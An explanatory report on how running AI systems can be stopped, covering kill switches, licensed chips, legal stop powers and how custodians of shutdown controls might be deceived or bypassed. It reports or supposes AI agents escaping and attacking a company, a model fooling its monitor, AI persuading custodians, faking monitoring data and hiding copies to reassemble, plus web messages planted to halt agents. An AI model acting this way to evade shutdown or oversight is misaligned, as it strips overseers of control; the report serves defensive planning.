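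The people who notice a problem may also not hold the control needed to stop it. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the open internet, and some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and it traced the attack to them four days later.

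The table below starts with the controls nearest the model. Arrangements differ between companies, so the entries describe common practice, except for the chip licence, which is only a proposal. The last column shows whether the system continues or halts when no custodian acts.

| Control point | What stops the system | Who may authorise it | How they authenticate the request | How service resumes | If nobody acts |
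|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process or session | The operating system ends the program | The engineer on duty, or a user for their own session | A login with the right permissions | Someone restarts the program | Runs |
| Access key | The service refuses requests that carry the key | The key's owner or an administrator | An administrator's login | An administrator issues a new key | Runs, unless the key expires |
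| Customer's account with a model provider | The provider slows or refuses the customer's requests | The provider's staff or automatic rules | A staff login and internal review | The provider lifts the limit or accepts an appeal | Runs |
| Model version | The provider stops offering the model | The provider's management | Internal approval, then an engineer's login | The provider makes the model available again | Runs |
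| Cloud account | The cloud company shuts down the customer's machines | The account's owner or the cloud company | The owner's login, or the cloud company's internal approval | The cloud company reopens the account and the owner restarts the machines | Runs |
| Data-centre network or power | Staff disconnect the cables or the electricity | The site's operator | Physical access, or a call through a known chain of command | Staff reconnect the site and restart machines in stages | Runs |
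| Chip licence (proposed) | The chip halts when its authorisation runs out | Whoever holds the signing keys | Stopping needs no request, but permission to continue carries a digital signature | The key holders sign a new licence | Stops |
| Legal order | The company that receives it uses one of the other controls | A court, minister or regulator with the necessary power | The company's lawyers confirm it with the issuing office | The authority lifts the order | Runs |

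### From the program to the power supply

An operating system can force any program to close, even one that has frozen. But many companies run a supervisor program that restarts anything that crashes. If an engineer closes an AI agent without also switching off the supervisor, the agent may be running again within seconds. A second copy may also be running on another server.

Revoking an access key blocks new requests, although one already in progress may finish. Some services issue temporary keys that expire after an hour or so, but software usually renews them automatically, so the agent keeps its access until somebody intervenes. Expiry stops the agent by default only if somebody has to approve each renewal.

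Closing a cloud account shuts down everything the customer runs there, including services unrelated to the agent. Cloud companies usually keep the data for a limited time afterwards, so the owner has to notice a mistaken closure fairly soon.

A data centre has batteries and usually diesel generators, which could keep the machines running for a day or more if the electricity company cut the supply, so the site's own staff have to disconnect the backup power too. Perez warns that a power cut may also corrupt the logs that investigators would need. Disconnecting the network preserves the logs and stops an agent from reaching the outside world, but training can continue inside the building.

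If a company downloads an open model and runs it on computers it owns or rents, the developer has no key to revoke or account to suspend. The remaining controls are the company's own, those of any cloud or data centre provider it uses, and the law.

### What model providers can switch off

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. These providers' access controls can apply to an organisation, a project or a single key. A provider can therefore cut off one misbehaving program without stopping everything else its owner runs.

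Providers can also throttle a customer by limiting how many requests it can make. All four publish such limits, and software that exceeds them receives an error message with an instruction to try again later. Anthropic's documentation lists limits of 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier and 4,000 for its highest numbered tier. Moving a customer from the highest numbered tier to the lowest would cut its maximum rate by a factor of 80, which would badly hamper a large fleet of agents. But 50 requests a minute is still 72,000 a day, more than enough for one agent to do harm.

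Anthropic's documented response to customers who break its usage policy escalates from throttling to suspension and then termination. Ansari describes this enforcement as opaque, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much evidence the company needs before it acts. Ansari finds that 15 of 20 possible controls on running models already use working commercial technology. None is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, because most depend on the server operator's cooperation.

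The best-documented withdrawal of a whole model was in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave a small group of cyber-defenders Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

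The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method narrow and already known, and then trained a filter that blocked it. Access returned in stages until Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

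The companies' published safety frameworks would have helped little in planning this. Perez finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying a model's development or release, but contain no commitment about stopping a model that is already running. OpenAI did restrict Astra, a model then in development, in August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk. It paused internal uses that did not meet stronger security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued.

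### Chips that need permission to run

Every shutdown control in use today requires someone to act, and most require that person to know where the machine is. Such controls are little use against a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection, because an "off" signal would never reach it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that halt unless they regularly receive permission to continue. The design has not been deployed.

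Petrie would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and checks independently whether it may continue:

1. The block generates a fresh random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number.
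3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, and checks that the licence matches its own number.
4. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

If *A* is the allowance and each licence is worth *L* operations, then

*A* → *A* + *L* for every valid licence

*A* → *A* − 1 for every operation

When *A* reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a thief who unplugs a chip needs a new licence to use it.

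The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence, as the challenge does in a passkey login. It has 128 bits, so the chance that it matches any earlier one is at most about 10⁻²⁵, even after a million chips have received licences twice a day for five years. The chip holds only the public key, so it contains no secret worth stealing.

An attacker normally needs only the easiest way in, but with so many blocks they would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie's main aim is to stop a covert project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so it matters less if a laboratory unlocks one. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

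The main design uses elliptic-curve signatures and fixes the public key permanently in the circuit. If someone broke that curve, nobody could repair the chips already sold. This risk has looked more serious since the cryptographic findings of December 2026. Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

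A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows. Each month it would require 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits and would on average know 25 of the next 50. Guessing the other 25 could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block allowed one attempt a second.

Such a chip can keep running until its licence expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down honest users, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. If the authorisers decide today to stop a chip that received a three-day licence yesterday, it may run for another two days. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner but leave less time to repair a broken connection. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently,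 so Petrie also recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places.

Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips. In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) suggests that industrial AI hardware should run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign an authorisation every week. Any one body could then stop the chips by refusing to sign. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Buterin would turn to this only if rules on legal liability proved too weak.

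The same signature would work for every device, so nobody could keep their own chips running while others stopped. Each of Petrie's licences is specific to one block on one chip, which would let an authoriser cut off a stolen shipment without affecting anyone else's chips.

But at two licences per block each day, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licences a day, far too many for people to approve. Software would have to sign them, so in practice the chips would run by default until somebody told the software to stop. To avoid this, people would have to regularly renew the software's own permission to sign. Buterin's scheme needs only one decision a week from each body, so people could make every decision themselves.

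### Who may pause a government AI project?

Technical controls also need rules about who may use them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) develops such rules for a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks).

Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could order an immediate halt to a training run. One designated contact would carry out the order without needing anyone else's approval. More senior staff would take turns as the contact, and while on duty they would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

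The person who called the halt might then have to justify it within an hour to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume. The US president could also order a halt, but only through the same person, because the data centre would have no outside network connection and therefore no remote switch.

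A staff member might abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but that could be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour limits the damage from a false alarm.

Giving everyone the authority to stop something doesn't mean that anyone will. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and got caught in an escalator. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Drills could reduce this danger in an AI project, and it would also help if some stages did not depend on anyone raising an alarm.

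Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, the technical team would have to present evidence of safety before training, after the first phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it more access. At each of these checkpoints, the project would stop unless a supermajority of the board agreed to continue. It would continue by default between checkpoints.

### Who has the legal power to stop an AI system?

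Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The others mainly let someone stop a service or one customer's use of it. Perez reproduces the legal texts, and the table shows their main provisions.

| Jurisdiction | Who may or must act | When | What they can stop |
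|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A company using a high-risk system must suspend it | It has reason to think that normal use presents a risk | Its own use |
| EU | National authorities may require withdrawal or recall | The system breaks the rules or presents a risk | Sales of the system and, through a recall, its use |
| EU | The European Commission may require withdrawal or recall | The Commission uses its powers over general-purpose models | The model's availability |
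| South Korea | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown | People face imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident occurs | The running system |
| China | Providers must stop generating illegal content, and regulators may suspend the service | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The content or the service |
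| California | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning of the breach | The customer has removed the system's ability to label AI content | That customer's use |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off switch. The person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it gives no public authority the power to use the button. If a system breaks the rules, a national authority can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, which is far too long if an agent is attacking a hospital. The Commission can back its power over general-purpose models with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties take effect in stages.

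South Korea's power is better suited to emergencies, because a company that receives a request must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the law spreads the power across the whole central government without creating a body to exercise it, so a company might receive an urgent request from an agency it has never dealt with. As Perez notes, giving more people the power to order a stop creates more opportunities for impersonation, so the recipient has to verify the sender's identity and authority.

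Vietnam divides responsibility more clearly than the other countries. Developers and providers have to act first and notify the authority, but the authority can order a suspension when necessary without waiting for them to fail to act.

The United States has no federal law for stopping a running AI system, so the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but receiving a report gives officials no power to stop the model.

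The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its records, which matters for investigating the incident and restoring service.

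Neither the bill nor any law in force covers the servers on which an agent's program runs, the chips or the power supply. No law provides for stopping an agent at several of these points at once, although one agent may depend on several companies in different countries. Perez proposes emergency orders to cloud companies and other infrastructure providers. Each order would name the activity to stop and the conditions for resuming it, and would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that the order was necessary.

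Perez also studied 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 cases, a stop would have been possible if the means or the authority had existed. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126. Among systems that acted with little supervision, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

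These results are weak evidence about software agents, because only six of the 30 cases involved them and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots. The overall figure also depends on counting harm from deepfakes as a legal gap. Two language models classified the incidents. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and found that five needed changing.

### Stopping an agent through what it reads

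The owner of a website attacked by someone else's agent usually holds none of these controls. But the agent has to read the site's pages, so the owner could try to stop it by placing a message there. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that measures how well this works.

They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts, for tasks such as collecting personal data or probing a site for weaknesses, on copies of websites built for testing. The second page each agent visited contained a message meant to stop it. The researchers tried four kinds:

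- a direct command to halt
- a legal warning that cited computer-crime laws
- a string of characters that a computer had optimised to trigger a refusal
- a hidden message, called AutoGuard, that a program had refined by trial and error against several models

They counted how often an agent stopped as soon as it saw the message, leaving out agents that had already refused the task. On average, AutoGuard stopped agents 47% of the time and the direct command 46%, compared with 23% for the legal warning and 4% for the optimised string. Results varied greatly between models, averaging 46% across the four messages for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Google's Gemma 4. The highest single result was 98%, for AutoGuard against a version of Grok 4.3 that could also see images.

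Those averages include agents whose operators had taken no precautions. When the researchers told the agents in advance to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's success rate fell from 57% to 16% and the direct command's fell from 63% to 8%. A competent attacker would give that instruction, so the lower figures are a better guide to a deliberate attack. Even these figures apply only if the agent sees the message, which it won't if it skips the page or the part containing the message.

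The messages also stopped agents doing legitimate work. A GPT-5.2 agent completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks with no message on the page, 22% with AutoGuard, and less than 1% with the direct command. A shop that put such a message on every page would turn away customers who buy through agents. Lee and colleagues suggest placing it only where misuse would do the most damage, such as on payment pages or pages where users can export large amounts of data.

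The researchers ran each test only once, and stronger models have appeared since. The method may become less effective as developers teach agents to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, since a message from a site's owner looks much like one from an attacker. Lee and colleagues would prefer an authenticated channel through which site owners could state rules that agents must obey. This would help with agents whose developers adopt the standard, but a site's owner would still have to shut other agents out of its own systems, as Hugging Face did.

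## Which shutdown controls hold when their custodians can be deceived?

An attacker might deceive the custodians of a shutdown control to prevent a justified stop, for instance by convincing an engineer that an alarm is only a test. An attacker might also trick them into stopping a system that works properly or restarting one that is still dangerous. A criminal, a hostile government or the AI system itself could pursue either aim.

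*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI, from monitoring it to cutting its electricity. The early responses could fail because the developer won't or can't act, because the system's own credentials and monitoring work against its operators, or because people can't agree quickly enough that the danger is real. A capable system could cause all of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown. It could also send them false monitoring data so they see no reason to order one.

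Custodians can still be deceived after a successful stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting restrictions before removing the threat brings back the original danger. A contained system may still be running, and may try to persuade the people investigating it. An attacker who failed to prevent the stop therefore gets another chance to deceive custodians when they decide whether to restart the system.

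### One person to stop, three to restart

Under a three-of-five rule, an attacker has to deceive three custodians either to cause a false stop or to prevent a justified one. A company could instead let any one custodian stop the system and require three to restart it. The table compares the two rules, assuming as before that the attacker has an independent 10% chance of fooling each custodian.

| What the attacker wants | Three of five for every decision | One to stop, three of five to restart |
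|---|---|---|
| Prevent a justified stop | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Cause a false stop | 0.9% | 41% |
| Cause a false restart | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Prevent a justified restart | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The one-person rule makes a justified stop very hard to prevent, but an attacker who tried once a month would cause about five false stops a year. The 0.001% chance of preventing a justified stop is also optimistic, because it assumes that five people all see the alarm and judge it independently. If only one engineer is watching at night, the chance is 10%. If a false dashboard has a 2% chance of fooling everyone at once, the chance of preventing a justified stop is at least 2%.

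Whether five false stops a year are tolerable depends on what they cost. Let *q* be the probability that the emergency is real, *H* the harm from letting a dangerous system run, and *F* the cost of a false stop. Stopping is the better choice when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*F*, or equivalently *q* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If a false stop costs $50,000 and a missed emergency costs $10 million, a custodian should stop the system whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.5%. If hospitals depend on the system and a false stop costs $5 million, the threshold rises to 33%. The one-person rule suits the first system much better than the second.

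A narrower shutdown causes less disruption. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) contrasts cutting the power to a single chip with cutting it to a whole data centre. Gruetzemacher proposes that more damaging steps against a hostile AI should need approval from higher authorities. A company could do something similar by letting any engineer pause one agent but requiring two people to stop a service that hospitals use.

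It is safer for a stop to last until a quorum of custodians ends it, and for the company to make sure that enough custodians can meet quickly. Letting a stop expire after an hour unless someone senior confirms it would limit the disruption, but an attacker could then get the system restarted just by delaying the senior person.

An attacker might also cause several false stops before the real attack so that people trust alarms less. Accidental false alarms slowed the response at Chainflip.

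### What happens if nobody acts

Today's controls leave a system running when nobody acts, so an attacker who wants to prevent a shutdown only has to persuade people to wait. People will agree to "Let's look at this on Monday" much more readily than to "give me the administrator's password", and the delay may leave no trace because nobody has signed or changed anything.

If the system stops by default, the attacker has to repeatedly get somebody to renew its permission to run. Each renewal leaves a signed record, and the organisation can require a quorum to approve it. With weekly renewals by three of five custodians, the chance of getting two false renewals in a row would be about 0.007% if the attempts were independent.

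Weekly renewals of an AI system's authorization to run probably wouldn't be independent checks, because the same false report could work two weeks running. Habit is a bigger weakness, since someone who has signed fifty uneventful renewals may sign the next one without reading it, and then the attacker hardly needs to deceive anyone. Renewal is a safeguard only if the signers look at evidence that might lead them to refuse, such as test results from a separate team or logs that the AI system cannot alter.

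Stopping by default also makes a false stop easier to cause, because an attacker only has to delay the signers. That means delaying three people under a three-of-five rule, but only one body under Buterin's proposal, which requires weekly signatures from three international bodies. If each body independently had a 10% chance of falling for a pretext, an attacker who tried all three would succeed about 27% of the time.

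Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. They would work like the rules that halt stock trading during a sharp fall, and if a breaker failed, the system would disconnect. He thinks they are generally poorly suited to the most extreme measures, such as shutting down power across a country, because a false trigger would be catastrophic.

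OpenAI also wants to remove people from some shutdown decisions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This would prevent an attacker from persuading an engineer to delay a shutdown. However, software can also misjudge a situation, as when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's reasoning that the model's environment was simulated. A sensible division is to let the software stop a system on its own but require a quorum of people to restart it.

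### Rating the controls

Five questions help to judge how well a control resists deception:

- Does it depend on a person's judgement?
- Can someone operate it remotely, so that an attacker can work from anywhere?
- Is there an easier way to restore the system than to stop it?
- Are its custodians independent of each other?
- Have they practised using it?

In the table, "weak" means an attacker could probably defeat the control by deceiving one person. "Medium" means the attacker would probably have to deceive several people, or someone at the site. "Strong" means several independent people would have to be wrong, even though each has evidence the attacker doesn't control. The ratings reflect common practice, and some companies will do better or worse.

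| Control point | Judgement? | Remote? | Recovery path | Independent custodians? | Rehearsed? | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process or session | Yes | Yes | One engineer restarts it | No | Routine use | Weak | Argument |
| Access key | Yes | Yes | One administrator issues another | No | Routine use | Weak | Evidence from similar resets |
| Customer's account with a model provider | Partly | Yes | Appeal to the provider | Separate from the customer | Routine use | Unclear | Too little published |
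| Model version | Yes | Yes | Management decision | Several people in one company | One public case | Medium | Argument and one case |
| Cloud account | Yes | Yes | Account recovery | Two companies, but one may be enough | Seldom | Weak | Evidence from similar resets |
| Data-centre network or power | Yes | The order, not the work | Slow restart on site | Separate operator | Mostly for keeping the site running | Medium | Argument |
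| Chip licence (proposed) | Only to renew | Depends on the design | New licence, backup keys | They could be | No | Strong if a quorum renews it | Argument |
| Legal order | Yes | The order, not the work | Authority lifts it | Yes | Hardly | Medium | Argument |

None of these ratings rests on a direct test, because nobody has published an attempt to deceive the custodians of an AI shutdown control. The evidence is strongest for access keys and cloud accounts, because attackers have repeatedly talked help desks into restoring ordinary employee accounts. An administrator who gives a caller a new login could probably also be persuaded to replace a revoked key. Requiring a second person for every replacement would improve the ratings for both controls.

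Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that a provider can stop a model for everyone at short notice. But a forged government letter with the same reported 90-minute deadline would put a provider under pressure, so it should already know which officials to call and at what number.

Data centres are better prepared to keep running than to shut down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres going after they lost their connection to the grid. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an AI system's power quickly. If private firms won't act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time. Tricking staff into restarting a data centre is harder than tricking someone into handing over an access key, because staff have to carry out the restart on site and in stages. But a caller might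 still persuade the site manager to delay the shutdown.

Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials need to know before issuing an emergency order: where the incident comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. An attacker could supply a false answer to any of these questions. Some of the answers, particularly the contact details, can be prepared before an emergency. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, adds that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. This uncertainty helps impersonators, since a company that doesn't know what a proper order looks like will struggle to recognise a false one.

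Restrictions built into chips have the best rating of these controls, but they do not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives them its lowest grade for technological readiness, which covers technology that has no working prototype or is still partly undefined. Data-centre restrictions get the highest grade, meaning that no technical obstacle stands in the way. For the next few years, improving the procedures around existing controls is therefore more practical than waiting for new chips.

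Rehearsal is one of the cheapest improvements. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber defence, argues that response plans are not enough without realistic exercises. In a realistic exercise for a shutdown control, someone impersonating a director would phone the duty engineer and ask them to cancel the stop. The drill should also stop a real system, because a simulated stop would not reveal a forgotten program that restarts it.

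### A call at ten past two

Suppose a company's AI agents order supplies for 40 hospitals. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the duty engineer gets an alarm that the agents have created login credentials nobody approved. The engineer starts a shutdown, which takes 15 minutes so that the agents can finish their open orders.

At ten past two the phone rings. The caller sounds like the head of operations, knows about the alarm, and says the security team set it off during a test. The caller tells the engineer to cancel the shutdown because the hospitals will run short of supplies. A message from the head's chat account confirms the order. An attacker has cloned the voice and taken over the account. The engineer has five minutes to decide.

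In design A, one engineer can both start and cancel a shutdown. If an attacker calls and persuades the engineer to cancel a shutdown, the agents keep running. The log records the cancellation with a plausible reason, and perhaps nobody reviews it until the next working day.

In design B, any one of five custodians can start a shutdown, but nobody can cancel it, and three of the five must approve a restart. A deceived engineer can only pass the request on to the custodians. Before approving, each custodian calls the head of operations on the number on file and checks a copy of the logs that the agents cannot change. If the head doesn't answer at night, the agents stay off until morning and the hospitals order by telephone.

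But suppose the attacker calls at five to two, before the alarm, and tells the engineer to ignore it. If nobody else is watching, design B works no better than design A, because the engineer never starts the shutdown.

Design C has the same rules as B, but the agents' permission to run also expires at nine every morning unless three of the five custodians renew it between eight and nine. An engineer who ignores the alarm gives the attacker about seven hours. At eight, the custodians see an unexplained alarm in the separate logs, and the attacker has to deceive three of them to keep the agents running past nine.

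Nobody knows how often a duty engineer would believe such a call. In the ViKing experiment, 33% of the participants who received the strongest warning still gave information to an automated caller. Using that rate as an illustration, if the attacker has a 33% chance of fooling each of five people, a three-of-five rule fails 20% of the time, which isn't much better than relying on one engineer. If calling back and checking the separate logs halves each person's chance of being fooled, the rule fails only 3.5% of the time. In this example, the independent evidence therefore reduces the risk more than the extra signatures do on their own.

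| Design | Attacker calls after the shutdown begins | Attacker calls before the alarm | A genuine order to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One engineer stops and cancels | 33% | 33% | Works at once |
| B. One stops, three of five restart after checks | 3.5% | 33% | Waits for three people |
| C. As B, with permission that expires daily | 3.5% | 33% until nine o'clock, then 3.5% | Waits for three people |

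The percentages are the attacker's chances of keeping the agents running or getting them restarted. The chance of a false stop moves in the other direction. To cause one in design A, an attacker has to fool the engineer on duty, which has a 33% chance of working. In B and C, fooling any one of five custodians is enough, and the chance rises to 86% if each acts on the call without checking. The hospitals should therefore expect false stops and keep another way to order supplies. With that backup, C is the best choice for agents that could do serious damage in a week, while B is enough if someone reliable is always watching and the possible damage is small.

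### Copies that no custodian can reach

All these designs assume the system runs on machines the custodians control, so they can't stop an open model that somebody else is running. A system that escapes might also copy itself. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They add that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to see.

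Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether it is technically possible once the system has spread to personal computers. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could hide pieces of itself on many consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them once restrictions ease. Nobody has seen an AI do this, but the possibility is another reason to require a quorum before lifting restrictions.

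Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined what the United States could do alone and quickly against an AI that had already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three options and finds none of them reliable:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 of them. Even then, ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and a metal-clad building without windows would cut it tenfold. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
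- Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread but would also disrupt essential services, and the network has too many alternative routes for a shutdown to be complete.
- Specialised AI could hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. This is speculative, and people might lose control of the hunter as well.

Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so the study isn't evidence against them. It does suggest that local measures have to work early, because the options that remain afterwards are terrible. Those later options would also be far more dangerous in the hands of deceived custodians, since an attacker who faked a global AI emergency might provoke a government into causing a real catastrophe.

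The practical response is to limit the number of copies of a dangerous model. Barnett and colleagues find that most plans for halting dangerous AI depend on protecting model weights and restricting the release of the most dangerous models. Shutdown controls cannot replace those measures. They also would not help much if a system's abilities grew very suddenly. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster data-centre shutdowns perhaps "a minor palliative" in that case.

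### When people depend on the system

A shutdown can also do harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that one could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Some critics see the switch as the greater danger, as the title of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) shows.

Dependence raises *F* in the earlier formula, so custodians have good reason to hesitate, and dependence also gives the attacker a better pretext. The caller in the scenario was persuasive partly because a shutdown really could have left hospitals short of supplies. If the hospitals had practised ordering by telephone, the engineer could have answered that they would manage until morning.

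Gruetzemacher similarly argues that governments are more likely to authorise a stop when they know the harm will be manageable. He recommends strengthening food and medicine supplies and the power system beforehand. These preparations would also help in many other emergencies, which makes them easier to justify than measures that only address an AI takeover.

### Hacking instead of deceiving

An attacker who can't deceive the custodians may be able to break into the computers that carry their orders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

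The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median cost and duration of a run were $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Human labour for a comparable attack would surely cost far more.

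AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Automated protection was running, but there were no human or AI defenders to respond. A well-defended company might have noticed the attack and stopped it. But real networks often contain old, forgotten systems, which the test network lacked.

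The simulation also had no real users to deceive, and the models still succeeded. A careful engineer is therefore not enough if the stop command travels over a network that an intruder controls. The intruder could block the command or make the agents appear stopped on the engineer's screen.

Making a system stop unless its permission is renewed helps here, because an intruder who blocks all messages also blocks the renewal. But the custodians must sign renewals on devices kept off the network, as the operators of the internet's root key do. If an online service signs automatically, an intruder can use it to renew the permission, much as the Binance thieves used the company's own signing service. In a data centre, a switch that staff operate by hand is a useful backup if they can see for themselves that the machines are off.

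### Wrong decisions without a deceiver

Custodians may also fail to stop a dangerous system when nobody has lied to them. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people would probably not press a shutdown button even if it worked. Its example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, after staff and investors objected. People who stop a valuable AI system should expect similar pressure, although the board was not trying to stop one.

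The facts may also be unclear. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack, and participants also wanted a detailed response plan in place beforehand. Without one, officials might spend the first hours arguing about whether they were facing a rogue AI or a foreign government while the attack continued.

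Agreeing on shutdown triggers in advance would help with both hesitation and deception. A company might decide that its agents stop whenever they create a credential that nobody approved, whatever explanation anyone offers. The engineer in the scenario would then have had no decision to make at ten past two. But an attacker who learns the triggers can deliberately set them off or narrowly avoid them, so custodians still need the authority to stop a system on suspicion alone.
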